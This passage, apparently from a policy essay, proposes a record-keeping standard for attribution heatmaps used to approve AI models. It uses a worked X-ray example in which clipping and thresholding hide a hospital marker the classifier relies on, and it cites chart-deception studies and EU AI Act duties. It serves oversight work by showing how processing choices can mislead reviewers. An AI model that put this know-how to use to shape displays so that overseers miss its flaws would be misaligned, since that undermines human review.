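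Scaling each image separately breaks the second rule, much as brightening only the control photograph would. Using one scale for all images would satisfy the rule but could turn weak maps black. The display can solve this by showing both versions, which is Springer's solution for blots.

Whole-image processing gives less protection with attribution displays than with photographs, because attribution scores already differ by region. A biologist who applies one setting to a whole photograph can't easily target a single band, but applying a threshold of 5 to all eight cells erases the marker as completely as a stamp tool would.

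Journals prefer linear adjustments, which suit photographs because most of their content is bright enough to see. In a heavy-tailed attribution map, a linear adjustment hides most of the evidence. A better test is whether a reader could undo the processing, which is possible with gamma but not with clipping. In the fireboat map, a gamma of 0.5 raises the pixel needed for 75% coverage from a brightness of about 10 to about 51 out of 255. Clipping achieved roughly the same brightness but made the top 1% of pixels look identical. However, gamma makes a marker cell with 30% of the top score appear at 55%, so the display would need a numbered colour bar, and somebody would have to test whether people read it correctly.

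Attribution displays need a different rule for colour because an attribution has no natural appearance. A biologist can publish a micrograph in plain grey and disclose any false colour added to it, but a designer of attribution displays always has to choose which shade means zero and which means strong. Readers would learn nothing from being told that the colours are false, so the useful requirement is the one for a numbered scale.

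The rule about originals needs the most extension to cover attribution maps. A summary by The Publication Plan quotes the image-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik's principle that "the images are the data". For attributions, the data are numbers produced by a method with a chosen baseline, noise level and number of samples. Rossner wants "raw" to mean completely unprocessed, but Grad-CAM discards negative values before a map exists to save. Schmied and colleagues accept that the meaning of "original" depends on the technique. For an attribution map, the record would have to include the raw map, the input, the exact version of the model and the method's settings, so that somebody could recalculate the map.

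Rules about image processing can't ensure that an attribution map is accurate. A faithful photograph of a gel is evidence about a real sample, but a display that matches its raw map perfectly may still be wrong about the model, because the attribution method may have introduced distortions. However, a biologist who doubts a faint band has to repeat the experiment, while an overseer with access to the model can black out the marker and run the model again to see whether the score falls.

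## A disclosure standard for displays used in safety decisions

Anyone who approves a model because of a heatmap also relies on the choices that turned its scores into colours. The standard below is a proposal for recording those choices, and no journal or regulator has adopted it. The ban on editing one part of a picture, the numbered colour scale and the requirement to keep the original come from scientific journals. The three groups of operations, the check on how far processing could change a conclusion, and the format of the record are new.

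The standard covers only displays on which a safety decision rests. Developers exploring their own models can colour the scores however they like.

### Three groups of operations

| What the display needs | Operations |
|---|---|
| A caption | Colormap, display range, linear scaling |
| The raw map alongside, and the share of attribution kept | Dropping signs, clipping, thresholding, smoothing, interpolation, overlaying on the image, redistribution, pruning, merging features |
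| Unacceptable as safety evidence | Editing one region, choosing settings for each case after seeing the result, silently removing scores outside the expected object |

A caption is enough when a reader with a colour bar could work back from a colour to its score. Linear scaling passes this test if the caption gives the range and the colour that stands for zero, but clipping and overlays fail it. A gamma adjustment passes in theory, but readers may not be able to undo one by eye, so treating it like clipping is safer.

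The operations that must be shown alongside the raw map are often useful, and the standard doesn't discourage them. It only requires that readers can see the original scores. Similarly, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a separate control for opening and closing, the two clean-up operations.

Alongside the processed map, the display needs to include the raw map, the total score for each region, and a link to the numbers. The raw map isn't enough by itself because heavy-tailed scores plotted on a linear scale appear mostly black.

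The unacceptable operations all let the designer's expectations determine what the overseer sees. The ban on choosing settings case by case extends the journals' rule on images that readers will compare. Developers may still use a rule that gives each image a different limit, such as clipping at the 99th percentile, if the rule is fixed beforehand. The last item includes the word "silently" because a developer may show a lung-only view if the full map stands beside it and the caption gives the amount removed.

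### How far processing could change a conclusion

Because a display can have full coverage and still mislead, as the clipped X-ray did, the record should also give the total change in the scores:

$$D = \sum_i |a_i - d_i|$$

Here $a_i$ is a cell's raw score and $d_i$ is its displayed score in the same units, before the software converts it to a colour. Changing one cell's score by one point changes the difference between two regions by at most one point. So if the display shows one region leading another by $G$ points, its true lead is at least $G - D$.

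| Processing | Coverage | Total change $D$ | Lead shown $G$ | True lead is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 5 hidden | 42% | 14 | Lung by 10 | −4 |
| Absolute values | 100% | 8 | Lung by 8 | 0 |
| Clipped at 3, signs kept | 100% | 8 | Marker by 6 | −2 |
| Plain three-cell average | 100% | 18.7 | Marker by 2 | −16.7 |
| Lung mask | 67% | 8 | Lung by 8 | 0 |

None of these displays can establish that either region leads, and the two regions tie in the raw scores. A display can also pass the check. If the marker cells had scored 1, 0 and 0, hiding everything below 5 would remove 7 points in total. The lung's displayed lead of 10 would then guarantee a lead of at least 3 in the raw scores, where its actual lead would be 7.

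The check assumes the worst about where the missing points were, so displays of real images will often fail it. When a display fails, the reviewer can't rely on the picture and needs the regional totals, though the conclusion may still be right.

### Why a caption is not enough

The closest evidence on correcting a misleading display comes from charts with truncated axes. If a bar chart's axis starts at 90 instead of 0, a bar for 100 looks twice as tall as a bar for 95. Raising the bottom of a heatmap's display range exaggerates differences in much the same way.

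Explaining to viewers that a truncated axis exaggerates differences doesn't remove the effect. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found that 83.5% of participants across five studies saw differences as larger when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after the researchers had taught viewers about it, and PhD students in quantitative fields were susceptible too. Its size may depend on the chart and its setting, since *Misleading graphs in context* (Driessen, Vos and colleagues) found truncated line charts less misleading than expected.

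An accurate picture seems to correct a misleading one better than an explanation does. In *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*, Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues tested four corrections on 441 people in the United States. All four helped, and an accurate version of the same chart helped most. The benefit was smaller but still present a week later.

The order of the two pictures may matter. In *A Lie Reveals the Truth*, Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier (2019) showed people a chart comparing access to safe drinking water in two towns and asked them to rate the difference, which was small, from 1 to 5. Each group had 75 people, and some could press and hold a control to switch between a full axis and a truncated one.

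| What participants saw | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Full axis only | 1.61 |
| Truncated axis only | 2.81 |
| Full axis, then truncated | 2.12 |
| Truncated axis, then full | 1.88 |

Only the version that ended on the full axis was significantly better than the truncated chart alone. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people often stick close to their first impression. But the two orders did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that order matters.

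A follow-up with 20 students suggests the same thing. Three of the five students who saw the full axis first accepted a deceptive claim, while none of the five who saw it second did. Two of those three trusted the truncated view more because it showed the numbers or the changes more clearly. An overseer could easily trust a crisp, thresholded heatmap for the same reason.

None of these studies used attribution maps. A thresholded heatmap needs an accurate alternative even more than a truncated bar chart does, because readers can recover the true values from the chart's axis but not from the heatmap. But the alternative may work less well for heatmaps, because a raw map of scattered pixels is much harder to read than a bar chart. For now, the sensible design is to show the thresholded and raw maps together at the same size. If the software can show only one at a time, it should show the raw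 map last.

### The record to file with each display

The record must contain enough information for another person to reproduce the display and judge what it leaves out. The completed record below is for the eight-cell X-ray. A developer has submitted a display that shows only one bright cell, in the lung, and cites it as evidence that the classifier uses the lung. The developer doesn't know about the hospital marker. The scores come from the running example, and the versions, dates and results for other networks are invented.

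| Entry | X-ray display |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | Approval for hospital use; "the model bases its pneumonia score on the lung" |
| Model and input | Classifier 2.3, test image 417 |
| Attribution method | Integrated Gradients, software version 1.4, 200 steps, black baseline; scores add up to 16, which matches the change in output |
| Operations, in order | 1. Set negative scores to zero. 2. Hide scores below half the maximum. 3. Divide by 10. 4. Apply a black-to-white colormap |
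| Who chose them, and when | Display team, 2 March; nobody had seen the test cases |
| Selection of cases | 40 drawn at random on 9 March from 1,200 positive predictions; all 40 filed |
| Coverage and total change | 42%; 14 points |
| Regional totals | Lung: 8 raw, 10 displayed. Everything else: 8 raw, 0 displayed |
| Parameter sweep | The lung leads in 7 of 18 displays; everything else is blank in 3 |
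| Removal test | Blacking out the lung lowers the output from 16 to 8; so does blacking out everything else |
| Randomised networks | 9 of 20 also produce a display with only the lung visible (p = 0.48) |
| Planted fault | A three-cell marker stays invisible at all four strengths tested |
| Raw scores | File name, checksum, storage location and the person who can release them |

The regional totals reveal the problem even though nobody has identified the marker. Half of the score came from outside the lung, and the display shows none of it. In the removal test, blacking out everything except the lung halves the output, which supports this finding without relying on the attribution method. A reviewer who then opens the raw map will find scores of 3, 3 and 2 in three neighbouring cells and see the hospital's lettering in the same place on the X-ray.

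The total for "everything else" has to be compulsory for this to work. If developers could choose which regions to list, this developer might have listed only the left lung, the right lung and the heart, and the marker would have stayed hidden.

With a black baseline, a completely black background gets a score of 0 whether or not the model uses it. Blacking out that area wouldn't show whether the model uses it either, because the picture wouldn't change. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes a radiologist's worry that a software vendor might set a consequential parameter badly, and gives the example of a default black baseline on X-rays, where black pixels can indicate a fracture. A reviewer who sees "black baseline" in the record should ask for a second map with a grey baseline.

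The developer could fix the display by adding the raw map and a caption:

"The left panel shows all scores on a blue–white–red scale from −10 to 10, with white at 0. The right panel shows only scores of 5 or more, which account for 42% of attribution magnitude. The area outside the lung contributed 8 of 16 points and is blank in the right panel."

For a language model's attribution graph, the full graph replaces the raw map. The record lists the share of influence that pruning kept, the completeness score, the share of influence from error nodes, and the features in each merged group. If someone simplified the graph by hand and nobody measured the completeness of the result, the record should state that. In the language version of the running example, the stricter cut-off removed all three features for the hospital's name. A list of the largest dropped features would have included them, with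 a combined contribution of 8.

### What the reviewer does with it

The reviewer reads the claim and the regional totals before looking at the picture, so that the picture doesn't bias how they read the numbers. The reviewer then picks a few cases, runs the listed operations on their raw scores and checks that they produce the same pictures. Someone other than the developer should do this, but it takes little skill if the record is complete.

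For most displays the reviewer can stop there. Any of the following should trigger a request for the raw scores of all the filed cases:

- The lead shown in the display is no greater than the total change.
- The total for everything outside the expected object is missing, or large enough to affect the decision.
- The claim fails under some reasonable setting in the sweep.
- Randomised networks often produce a similar display, or the display misses a planted fault.
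- Somebody changed a setting after seeing the cases.
- The reviewer can't reproduce the picture.
- The developer claims that something is absent, such as any use of hospital markings.

In the X-ray example, five of the seven triggers apply. First, the display shows the lung leading by 10 points after a total change of 14. Second, the rest of the image contributed half the score. Third, the claim fails in 11 of the 18 displays in the sweep. Fourth, almost half of the randomised networks produce the same picture and the display misses the planted marker, which together count as one trigger. Fifth, the picture can't be rebuilt until the developer states which of two tied software defaults it used.

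The record lists four operations but omits the step that enlarged eight cells to the size of the X-ray. The software could have done this with plain blocks or with interpolation.

If the raw scores don't settle the question, the reviewer should run a removal test on the doubtful region. If the developer can't or won't supply the scores, the display can stay in the file as an illustration, but the reviewer should not count it as evidence.

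Some reviewers may be AI models that read charts as images, and they benefit from the numbers too. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2025) compares six ways to help such models with misleading charts. Answering from an extracted data table instead of the chart worked best, raising accuracy by 15.4 to 19.6 percentage points. Using the table also made some models less accurate on ordinary charts, while redrawing the chart caused no significant loss on those charts. An AI reviewer should probably get both the table and the chart.

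### Objections

Readers often ignore captions, and the evidence from truncated charts suggests that even attentive readers don't fully correct for the distortion a caption describes. So the standard puts the raw map in the picture and doesn't rely on words to disclose any operation that loses information. The detailed record is for one reviewer with time to read it. A doctor glancing at the display would see only the two maps and the line of totals.

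Raw maps can confuse people, and some users have good reasons to want a cleaner picture. Boggust et al. interviewed a computational biologist who preferred methods that highlight few features, because colleagues would otherwise have to work through hundreds of amino acids. But a developer of attribution methods wanted to see every relevant feature, to check that models had not learned spurious correlations. An overseer's task is closer to the developer's. Showing both maps serves both needs, though it takes more screen space.

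Keeping records takes time, though software can fill in most of the entries. The display program already stores the operations, their order and their settings, and it can calculate coverage and total change from numbers in memory. A sweep of 18 displays reuses the same raw scores. Tests on randomised networks take more computation. Running 20 networks on 40 images with 200 steps each requires 160,000 gradient calculations, or just under an hour at 50 per second. Planting a fault means training new networks, which may take far longer, but a developer needs to do it only once for each model design and display pipeline.

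The hardest problem is that a developer can fill in every entry honestly and still choose flattering cases. A random draw helps, preferably one that the reviewer makes after the developer has fixed the settings. If a fault affects a share $q$ of cases, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A random sample of 40 cases has an 87% chance of including at least one affected case if the fault affects one case in 20, but only a 33% chance if it affects one in 100. Reaching 95% for the rarer fault would take 299 cases.

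An experiment on cherry-picked line charts suggests how to do better. In *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 487 people. Participants saw a chart of one stock or one country's COVID-19 infections, with a caption that praised a mediocre performer as one of the best. Some charts also had comparison lines, which the researchers selected in five ways. Participants then estimated where the stock or country ranked.

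Comparison lines reduced the average error in people's estimates by 5.3 points out of 100 for COVID-19 and 3.25 for stocks. Lines chosen to represent the whole dataset generally worked best, and random ones also helped. Lines for similar countries or companies, picked by a language model, were unreliable. In the COVID-19 charts, people's estimates were worse with them than with no comparison. A group of similar cases can be unusual as a whole, which makes the featured one look better or worse than it is.

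A developer who picks "comparable" X-rays to accompany a display could mislead a reviewer in the same way. The file should contain a random sample plus cases from fixed points in the whole test set. For example, the developer could rank all 1,200 positive predictions by the share of attribution outside the lung and file the cases at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, along with the ten highest, which are the most likely to reveal a marker.

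The same experiment suggests a risk in disclosure itself. Participants trusted the charts with comparison lines more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, although the captions still overstated the case. Their trust may have been reasonable, since those charts were more informative. But a long, tidy record could also make a weak display look credible, and a reviewer who checks only that every entry is filled in would give the developer credit just for completing the record.

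### Existing documentation and legal duties

Saliency cards are the closest existing documentation. Boggust and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on attribution methods and 33 evaluations, then chose ten attributes for a standard summary. Some describe how a method works, such as whether it gives the same map every time and how much the map depends on the method's settings. Others cover whether the map responds to changes in the input, the label or the model, and how people perceive the result. All eight interviewees who had used attribution methods chose them by popularity.

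One of the ten attributes, perceptual correspondence, concerns whether the signal people see matches the scores. But a card describes a method in general, so two displays of the same Integrated Gradients scores, one complete and one with the marker hidden, would have the same card. The record's entry on the method can cite a card instead of repeating the method's known weaknesses.

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model and its safety tests. Developers largely decide for themselves which figures to include and how to describe them, so a system card may contain a simplified graph without a list of what was removed.

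*Article 13* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them "concise, complete, correct and clear information", including what they need to interpret the systems' output. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explanation techniques to several Article 13 duties.

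The required technical documentation comes closer to the proposed record. Under Annex IV, it must include a basic description of the user interface, an assessment of the measures that help users interpret outputs, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

| Document | What it covers | Explicit duty to disclose display processing? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
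| Saliency card | An attribution method | No | Voluntary |
| System card | A model and its tests | No common rule | Format largely up to the developer |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Information for users; human oversight | No | Not yet in application |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Technical documentation | No | Not yet in application |
| Proposed record | One display | Yes | Proposal only |

Neither the two articles nor the annex mentions clipping, thresholds, smoothing or raw scores. A regulator could argue that instructions aren't "complete" if they explain a heatmap's colours but omit a threshold that hides more than half of the attribution. That reading seems fair to me, but nobody can test it until the duties apply.

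The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to products under existing EU safety law. These products include medical devices, so a pneumonia classifier that needs outside certification would come under the rules in August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

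A different transparency duty, Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it concerns matters such as telling people they are talking to an AI system and labelling deepfakes. It doesn't cover attribution displays.

Authorities will have some ways to obtain what a display leaves out. The EU's AI Office can order companies to give access to the systems it supervises, explain them and retain relevant data. These include many systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model. Chapter XII of the EU AI Act sets fines for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. It is unclear whether a heavily thresholded heatmap would count as misleading, but a provider that had filed the raw scores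 with it would have a much better defence.

Providers can start without a new rule. *TechOps* (2025) already offers templates for the Act's technical documentation, and a provider could attach the display record to the signed test reports that Annex IV requires.
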